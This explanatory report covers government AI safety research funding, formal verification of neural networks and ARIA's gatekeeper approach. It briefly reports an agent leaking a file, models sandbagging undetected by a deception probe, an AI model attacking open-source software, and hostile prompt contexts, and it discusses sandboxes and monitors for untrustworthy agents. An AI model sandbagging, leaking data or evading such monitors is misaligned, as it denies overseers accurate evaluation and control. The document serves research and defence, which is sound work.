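If the agent leaks the file in 16 of 20 replays with the message and in 1 of 20 without it, the estimated effect of the message is $0.80-0.05=0.75$. The message is very probably the main cause, and the responsible official can keep the agent and put a better filter in front of it. If the leak happens equally often either way, the message is probably not the cause. If the cause is a tendency from training, every other organisation using the model may have the same problem, and the official should warn them.

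Investigators can do all of this without looking inside the model, but looking inside would help them decide what to test. Testing all 212 steps with 20 replays each would take 4,240 replays for one incident, not counting comparison runs. A tool that narrowed the search to five likely steps would reduce that to 100. DARPA also suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures and for ways to connect odd behaviour with a particular part of training.

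DARPA says it wants operators to be able to "fully trace, audit, and understand" an agent's decisions. That is a very high standard, given that the Jacobian lens can't show how the words in its readings are related. Even without full understanding, a short list of likely causes of a decision would be valuable if investigators could test each one.

### The rest of the June list

One of the remaining interpretability challenges is to find, without access to the model's internals, the causes of failures that emerge over many steps. This would suit an agency that buys a closed model. Another is to generate explanations automatically for different kinds of user. DARPA warns that this could produce fluent but unfaithful explanations that people trust too much, a danger that Explainable AI's user studies also faced. The last is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research when their work is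 beyond human experts. DARPA wants such systems to provide evidence that others can check, including proofs and code.

Formal-methods groups will find more to do under control and robustness. One control challenge is to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA wants to move from "best practices" to sandboxes that are provably secure by construction, and it tells researchers to assume the agent inside may be untrustworthy. A proof about the sandbox could then hold even if no one understands the agent, as with the approval software in the email example. DARPA's earlier HACMS programme gave it experience with proofs about ordinary software.

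Checking every action before it happens could make an agent too slow to be useful. DARPA suggests making only high-stakes actions wait for approval and auditing the others later, perhaps by sampling. The proof would then cover only the actions that wait, so someone would still have to classify actions correctly as high or low stakes. A robustness challenge also includes provably secure protocols for groups of agents, some of which an enemy may have taken over.

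### What changed in the second list

DARPA said in June that it would update the challenges every six months. The second list is on *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a site run by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform. It has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance.

| Research area | June 2026 | Second cycle |
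|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Five challenges: causes inside the model, long-run failures seen from outside, automated explanation, agents, and AI for science | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability |
| Control | Five challenges: steerability, the origin of components, sandboxes, intervention at run time, and predictive evaluation | Enforce authorised bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experiments |
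| Robustness | Five challenges: corrupted training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents, continual learning, and benchmarks | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | None | Verify scientific outputs that exceed human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time |

The interpretability challenges are now more clearly about decisions. Their guiding question is whether researchers can detect an emerging failure early enough to act, establish its cause and find a way to correct it. An official can act on an early warning, whereas "automated interpretability at scale" mostly describes a tool. The two challenges could easily include the causal and agent work from June, although agents and automated explanation no longer have their own headings.

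Checking AI-generated science has moved from interpretability to assurance, where it fits better. Assurance also covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. This matters for safety cases because an argument that was sound for one version of a model may fail after an update or when the model is used for a new task.

The control of autonomous research now has its own heading too. In June it appeared only in the sandbox challenge, as an example about what to do if an AI scientist goes wrong.

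### Money, models and awards

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities in June, describes projects of up to a year, costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. For the first cycle, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads, and a fixed length of 12 months.

The total budget appears to be modest. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces a government announcement that lists $40 million beside AI Forge. That would pay for 26 projects if all of it went to awards at the first-cycle limit.

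Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the process, passes the proposals to a governing council. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. The winners present their results to the council at the end. National laboratories may not take part, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

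DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, so most interested universities will get nothing in any one year. GovSignals shows the first cycle as closed. An undated copy of the AI Forge site lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

Access to models may matter more than money. DARPA promises university researchers access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, and GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing or model credits they will need, which don't have to fit within their main budget. But credits for a commercial model normally provide only black-box access, which is enough to study failures from outside but not to find their internal causes. To look for those causes, a team would need open-weight models or a special arrangement with a company.

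AI Forge does well on openness. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so outsiders could check and reuse the tools.

### One-year projects and monthly models

A team that started in January 2027 would present its results in January 2028. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, they would grow nearly sixfold in that time. DARPA would probably have published two new lists of challenges by then.

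CAISI works to a very different timetable. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its guidance still takes months, though. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on evaluating how much AI adds to people's abilities, opened for public comment on 24 November, and the comment period alone lasts until 22 February.

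A one-year project therefore can't help an official decide whether to worry about next month's model, but it could produce a method that works on many models. This is roughly DARPA's argument for the programme. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's launch announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge argues that companies have the large models and computers while universities do deep research and train people, so work that needs both is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone". DARPA adds that companies neglect many national-security problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

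That argument is convincing for a problem such as keeping an agent from leaking secrets between classified networks. It is weaker for interpretability in general, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have strong teams working on it. The better reason to pay universities for interpretability research is independence, because if only the developers can apply a method, the government has to rely on their word.

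The one-year projects are also rather short for deep research. Explainable AI lasted four years, and a doctorate often takes longer. A year is enough to turn a promising method into a usable tool, or to show that it fails on larger models, but a new theory of how networks work would take longer. Researchers may apply again in later cycles, though their proposals would have to fit the challenges DARPA was advertising at the time.

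DARPA could reduce the timing problem by testing each tool on a model released after the project began. CAISI's staff, rather than the tool's inventors, would have a week to apply it. A tool that needed months of adjustment for each new model would fail, even if it had worked well on the old one.

### Funding, agreements and procurement

AI Forge covers only part of what some advocates want. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo from around the time of the Action Plan, argues that human-level AI might arrive as early as 2027, while a reliable understanding of models' internals might take five to ten years. Governments would then have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that use them.

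The memo first proposes making interpretability a strategic priority in the national research plan and funding it through grants, prizes, tax credits and other means. The government could also promise to be the first buyer of interpretability tools, which would give companies a reason to build products that testers can use. AI Forge funds research but includes no promise to buy the tools.

The second proposal is for research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts would attack a system to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and the researchers would then try to explain and fix them. This suits the pace of releases better than a yearly competition, because researchers with an agreement already in place could start as soon as testers found a weakness. They would also be studying real failures instead of planted ones.

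The last proposal is about procurement. Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would prefer more interpretable systems, and would count ignorance of a system's workings as part of its cost. One simple way to do this would be

$$\text{adjusted cost}=\text{price}+p\times L,$$

where $L$ is the loss from a serious failure and $p$ is the chance that one gets past the available checks. Suppose an opaque system costs $9 million and an interpretable one $10 million, and a failure would cost $100 million. If the chance is 3% for the opaque system and 1% for the other, their adjusted costs are $12 million and $11 million, and the agency should buy the interpretable one.

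Procurement would give companies a stronger incentive than a research grant, but nobody knows how to measure the difference between those two percentages. The memo says that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and expresses hope that the research in its other proposals will help. If agencies introduced the preference too early, suppliers could win contracts with explanations that convinced buyers, even if those explanations did not accurately describe how the model works.

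## Proofs about neural networks, from aircraft collision avoidance to small transformers

A supplier's explanation of its model can convince a buyer and still be wrong, but a proof about the network is harder to fake because it has to follow from the network's weights. Until 2017, the specialised tools for finding such proofs could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Then researchers at Stanford University applied a new tool to networks that engineers were considering for use in aircraft.

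### Forty-five networks that tell a drone when to turn

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored its rules in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small neural networks could do the same job in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks would give sensible instructions.

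Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five instructions: "clear of conflict" (carry on as before) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score. The network has 300 hidden units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the values in the previous layer and applies a function called a ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, so a negative sum becomes zero.

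Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still left untested situations between the tested ones.

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. In the earlier notation, $P$ sets ranges for the distance, angle and speeds, and $Q$ states that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. They proved that no input satisfies both $P$ and $Q$ for any of the 42 networks to which the property applies. The proofs took just under eight hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

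Other proofs were much slower. Proving a property about distant, slow aircraft took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the remaining four. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours.

Some properties turned out to be false. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, but the tool found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so after an order to turn they may go on recommending a turn. The researchers report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement had been too strict. Another violation was a real fault, in which a network's output differed from the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

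### Three bounds on a very small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how these proofs work. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, and the output is

$$y=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference $x_1-x_2$. Each unit therefore outputs something between 0 and 2, so $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether $y$ can exceed 2.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same $x_2$. The first unit reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$ and the second only when $x_2=-1$, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

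Linear relaxation does better. It replaces each bent function with a straight line that lies on or above it. For any $z$ between −2 and 2,

$$\max(0,z)\leq \frac z2+1,$$

with equality at both ends. Applying this to both units gives

$$y\leq\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1=x_1+2\leq 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels out, which is why the bound is tighter. It is still above 2.5.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, so there are four combinations, and in each one $y$ is a linear expression.

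| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | $y$ equals | $y$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or more | zero or more | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| zero or more | negative | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| negative | zero or more | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

So $y$ never exceeds 2, and the requirement holds. The input $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ gives exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

None of these methods can produce a false bound, but interval arithmetic and linear relaxation can fail to prove a property that holds. An inconclusive result from either therefore gives the tester no information about whether the network is safe.

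A verifier can also combine the methods to check fewer cases. If $x_1+x_2$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and interval arithmetic shows that the second outputs at most 2, which proves the requirement for the bottom two rows of the table together. If the requirement had been $y\leq 3.5$, linear relaxation would have proved it without splitting into cases. Proofs tend to be quicker when a network meets its requirement by a wider margin.

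### Why no tool can always be fast

A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about $2\times10^{90}$ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. The latter is far more than any computer could check one by one.

Reluplex avoids most of them. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The tool searches for an input that would violate the property. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value the ReLU function would give, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the tighter bounds determined how all the others would behave. For the property about an aircraft directly ahead, the tool needed an average of about 1,240 splits per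 network.

But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, in this case by running the network on a proposed violation, but nobody knows how to solve the problems quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

To show that finding a violation is hard, the researchers turned a famous logic puzzle into a neural network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of statements such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every statement holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is $1-C$. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate a statement with parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

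$$c=1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr).$$

The value of $c$ is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all $n$ statements, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach $n$. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case, such as a network built to encode a hard logic puzzle, and a collision-avoidance network is not built that way. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can promise in advance how long a proof will take, which is a problem for testers with a launch deadline.

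### How far the tools have come

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The tests still include ACAS Xu, now with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds each, although some originally took days. Engineers can try such proofs themselves with MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example in the company's commercial software.

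The tool in that example, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. Like the small example above, it uses linear relaxation and case splitting, but it also adjusts its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible and uses graphics processors for speed. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it also won every year from 2021 to 2025. Their addition to the tool discards parts of the input range that can't contain a violation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this can more than halve the running time for one kind of control problem.

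Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, wrote the code. Vibecheck beat several tools that research groups had developed over years, so AI may soon make good verifiers much easier to build.

It also makes the tools' reliability a more pressing concern. If a tool reports a violation, anyone can check by running the network. If it reports no violation, users have to trust the whole tool, because the competition doesn't require a proof that a small proof checker could confirm. The organisers discourage mistakes by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding only 10 for a right one. They also include problems with known answers, among them 100 logic puzzles converted into networks.

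Computers only approximate real numbers, which causes further trouble. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The organisers tightened this rule in 2026, but concede that rounding can still affect the result in very close cases.

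The largest network in the competition, a photograph classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tests allow only a single pixel to change. Other networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, and the size of a verified network means little unless the property proved is also stated.

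The competition's image-classifying transformers are closer in design to language models. They have around 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and researchers simplified them to make verification possible. The property to be proved is that the network's label for an image stays the same if each of the image's 3,072 colour values changes by at most 1/255 of the full range. These networks correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered images. Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind two of the sandbaggers in UK AISI's blind test, is about a million times larger.

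Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One contributor to the competition trained several image classifiers this way and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The figures below are for a standard dataset of small images in ten categories.

| Network | Largest change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct despite any such change | Ran out of time |
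|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider of the first two networks may actually be the more robust. Its 60.3% reflects the limits of the verifier as much as those of the network, and would have risen to 74.6% if every unfinished proof had succeeded.

### What has been proved about language models

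The competition includes language problems, but its networks for these have only about 4,000 parameters. They classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The property to be proved is that the small network gives the right label everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody tried might fall outside the box.

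According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the standard verification methods still apply only to small networks, but progress should eventually allow proofs of individual properties for models with billions of parameters.

One kind of guarantee already exists for models of that size. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a single prompt and an automatic check, such as a program that looks for insecure code, and computes firm limits on the probability that the model's answer passes the check. The paper applies this method to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using checks for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language.

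The method doesn't follow intervals through the network. It runs the model in the normal way and uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of answer $s$, the quantity to be bounded is

$$P=\sum_{s\text{ passes}}\mu(s).$$

There are too many possible answers to check them all, so the method starts with the most likely beginnings, extends them token by token, and checks each answer when it is complete. Suppose the answers that passed so far have a total probability of 55%, those that failed have 15%, and the remaining 30% is unexplored. Then $P$ must lie between 55% and 85%. If the tester requires at least 90%, the prompt has already failed, even if every unexplored answer would pass.

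Sampling can miss this kind of problem or give a different result each time. Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a rigorous sampling-based method, with fewer runs of the model.

Certifying that a prompt is safe is much harder than showing that it is unsafe. At a threshold of 90%, a tester can show that a prompt is unsafe by finding bad answers whose probabilities add up to just over 10%, but to certify it as safe the tester must find good answers whose probabilities add up to 90%. Suppose every answer is 100 tokens long and the model's most likely token always has a probability of 90%. The most likely answer then has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so the tester would have to check at least about 34,000 answers. For a report of several pages, there would be far too many to check.

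The guarantee also applies to only one prompt and one written answer, so it would not cover a case like GPT-6 Astra's attack on open-source software, which took many steps and depended on how the environment responded. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a logic of time and probability to check statements about how a text develops over several generation steps. These statements also concern the generated text, not its effects on the world.

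A government tester can compute the bounds without the model's weights, but needs its full list of next-token probabilities. If the model is open-weight, anyone can recompute the bounds.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use only a network's general structure and weights, without any explanation of how the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation, taken from interpretability research, could make a proof shorter.

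The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, the component that determines how much each number in the input contributes to the output. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. They wanted to prove a lower limit on this accuracy over all possible inputs, a property that is easy to state exactly.

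There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on every one. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by about 64, and a list of ten numbers has more than a billion billion possible inputs.

The researchers looked inside the models and found a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it is attending to. If the input contains 50 and 49, the 50 gets more weight and the model answers 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

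Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right when the other numbers are mixed. Further shortcuts involve analysing parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about each. The table gives the length of each proof, measured by the amount of computation, and the average accuracy it guarantees.

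| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts treated separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The most simplified version | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points, which is a very good trade-off. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 points, which is a much worse one.

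The shortest proofs are loose for the same reason interval arithmetic was loose in the small example. Both treat two parts separately and so assume the worst input for each, even when no single input is the worst for both. The correction in the third row separates what varies a lot from what hardly varies, and doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

Proofs can also help interpretability, because the bound helps to measure how faithful an explanation is to the network. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type on different models and found that the guarantee was usually stronger where the explanation fitted better, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

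*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later recommended the method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanisms, and it cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). For now, judging explanations may be a more useful application than providing guarantees. Nobody would deploy a safety system on a guarantee of 70%, but if one explanation yields 70% and another yields 35% with an equally long proof, researchers have a reason to prefer the first, regardless of which sounds more convincing.

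### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, one simple pattern in the attention weights was about 600 times stronger than the next. Even so, when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind that pattern and assumed the worst about how the leftovers combined, the error they had to allow for was far larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

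Suppose, for example, that 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. In the worst case, they all shift the score the same way and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof fails because it must cover the worst case. With many layers, the worst-case error from one layer feeds into the next and grows.

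Computing exactly how the leftover errors combine would solve the problem but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would limit the approach however good interpretability becomes. They suggest settling for arguments about typical behaviour, which are weaker than proof. Their models also lacked some standard components of real language models, and they admit that the proofs gave them no really new insights into how the models worked.

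### A requirement that nobody can write down

The other obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power. Formal verification needs a precisely stated question, and a government tester has no precise way to ask whether a model gives useful help with building a weapon.

Engineers can define an aircraft "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. The weapon question would need a formula that picks out every relevant request in any language, including requests written in code, presented as fiction, or spread over ten harmless-looking questions. A second formula would have to pick out every useful answer. A list of forbidden words would block a history essay and miss an answer that referred to "the second ingredient". Whether an answer is useful also depends on the reader, which no formula over the tokens alone can take into account. An experienced chemist, for example, may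 need only a hint.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, says that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* adds that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of how a text can change while keeping its meaning. More powerful verifiers will not solve either problem. People can also get a requirement wrong even when it is easy to write down, as they did with the one that 35 ACAS Xu networks harmlessly violated.

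A tester can use an automatic judge in place of the missing formula. Wadhwa and colleagues do this, and acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check. If the judge fails to detect harm in answers in code, a model that always answers in code will get a perfect certificate.

One reply is to prove narrower things. A tester can state precisely that a model must not reveal any address on a given list, or that its code must pass a particular security scanner. But if a program can check each answer, a developer can run it on every answer and block the failures without proving anything about the network. This will usually be cheaper for a model that only the developer runs. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter. A proof is also more useful when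 the requirement connects many inputs, as when similar images must get the same label, because checking a single answer can't establish that.

Another possibility is to verify a small network that guards a large one. The competition's sentence classifiers have been proposed as filters of this kind, in a paper that also mentions European rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A small verified network could recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human, and ordinary software could give a fixed, truthful reply. This currently seems to be the most practical use of network verification for language models. It works best for requests that are easy to recognise, and requests for help with weapons are often hard to recognise.

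Statistical certificates do not cover every input. Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a large collection in which various hostile instructions surrounded the same request, then computed bounds for each prompt. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile contexts were risky, for every model and task they tried. This rigorous finding about models in actual use could support a decision not to deploy one of them. A similar certificate of safety would be weaker evidence, because attackers choose their prompts and have no reason to draw them from the tester's collection.

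Interpretability might one day help researchers specify what to prove. If they found the activations that represent weapons or deception, they could try to prove that these stay below some level for a whole range of prompts. The proof would be useful only if they had found the right activations. In UK AISI's blind test, the deception probe did not detect Oak's sandbagging, so a proof about the probe's score could have been correct without showing that Oak was honest.

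## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover a network's instructions to an aircraft, but not what happens in the air afterwards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed proving things about an AI system's effects on the world. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

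The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea. It has since cancelled the part that would have trained AI systems to meet such guarantees. The programme's newest projects use AI to protect software from attack.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce evidence, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

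For an AI controller that balances supply and demand on a power grid, the world model would describe the power stations, cables, weather and customers. Engineers can estimate probabilities for some of these, for instance from years of weather records. For others they may know only a range, such as how much power a factory could suddenly draw. The framework has to handle both, and the guarantee has to hold for every value in the range.

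The specification is harder to write, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for ARIA's programme, suggests comparing the controller with doing nothing. The specification would limit the probability that the controller harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine:

$$P(\text{harmed with the controller, unharmed without it})\leq\varepsilon.$$

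Suppose blackouts would injure ten people a year without the controller and three with it, including one who would have been unharmed without it. The controller cuts injuries by 70%, but this specification counts only the one injury it caused. The people who bear the risk should decide whether that is the right way to count and how small $\varepsilon$ should be. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally settle these questions by collective deliberation.

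The framework allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets its specification, and the next strongest is a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that converges on the correct value as computation increases, though it could still be too low when someone uses it.

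They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but those engineers were developing a theory of iron and steel, while a world model for AI may need a theory of how people behave.

### How a gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple's plan turned the framework into a workflow he called a gatekeeper. General-purpose AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification. The experts would then audit both, because every later step depends on them. Developers would adapt an AI model into a specialised controller that is easy to verify. Other AI models would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small proof checker would accept or reject the proof.

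Dalrymple also considered checking the controller's decisions while it runs. If the grid controller tried to disconnect a power line, the gatekeeper would let the command through only with a valid proof that the risk of a blackout stayed below the agreed limit. Without one, a simpler backup controller would take over. It might run the grid less efficiently, but it would have stronger guarantees and be safe in a wider range of situations. A monitor would also compare incoming measurements with the world model and warn the operators if the two stopped matching.

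Because a machine checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the AI models that write them. People still have to trust the world model and the specification, which an AI model will also have helped to write.

### A certificate in five numbers

A proof about a controlled system is often a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a large battery overheats after a fault, and a controller adjusts the cooling once a minute. The world model has five temperature bands, from normal up to fire, and the incident ends when the battery returns to normal. Each minute the battery has at most a 9% chance of moving up one band, and otherwise it moves down one. It starts in the "warm" band.

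The certificate assigns a number $V$ to each band.

| Band | $V$ now | Highest expected $V$ a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Warm | 0.001 | $0.09\times0.01+0.91\times0=0.0009$ |
| Hot | 0.01 | $0.09\times0.1+0.91\times0.001\approx0.0099$ |
| Very hot | 0.1 | $0.09\times1+0.91\times0.01\approx0.0991$ |
| Fire | 1 | (the calculation stops here) |

$V$ is never negative, it never rises in expectation, and it is at least 1 in the unsafe state. These facts show that the chance of a fire is at most 0.1%.

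To see why, let $q_T$ be the probability that a fire has started within $T$ minutes, and stop changing $V$ once it has. The expected value of $V$ after $T$ minutes is at most 0.001, because it started there and never rises in expectation. The cases with a fire contribute at least $q_T\times1$ to that expected value, and the other cases can't reduce it because $V$ is never negative. Therefore

$$q_T\leq \mathbb{E}[V_T]\leq V_0=0.001.$$

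This holds however large $T$ is, so the chance of the battery ever catching fire is also at most 0.001, or 0.1%. Mathematicians call a quantity like $V$ a supermartingale. If the chance of moving up is exactly 9% every minute, the true risk is about 0.087%, only slightly below the bound. The bound also holds if the chance varies unpredictably from minute to minute, as long as it never exceeds 9%.

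Checking this certificate takes three lines of arithmetic. A real battery has a continuous range of temperatures, so $V$ would be a function, and the checker would have to confirm the inequality at every point. For complicated systems, researchers now train a neural network to serve as $V$. The checker then has to prove something about that network, which involves the difficulties described in the previous section, though the network can be much smaller than a language model. ARIA has funded researchers including Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham to work on supermartingale certificates, according to its *Safeguarded AI* project list.

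The weak point is the 9%. If a worn fan makes the battery move up a band 20% of the time, the true risk of fire is about 1.2%, twelve times the certified limit. The certificate would still pass every check, because the checker tests it only against the model. A cautious engineer could assume 20% from the start, but then no certificate could guarantee a risk below 1.2%. If the specification required 0.1%, the engineer could not certify the controller, even if the fan was fine and the battery was safe.

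### The trouble with modelling the world

A world model that leaves out a worn fan has a small gap, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the gaps would be enormous for the most serious AI threats. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Flawless software would therefore only cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

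Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson considers a proof that a given DNA sequence will not cause harm. One of the most advanced simulations of a living cell, from 2022, covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same complaint, comparing the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

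People are even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, the modeller would need to know who will read it. Dickson points out that it isn't clear whose mind to model, because somebody might post the answer online or put it into a political speech.

Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of the world. Google researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes for the map alone.

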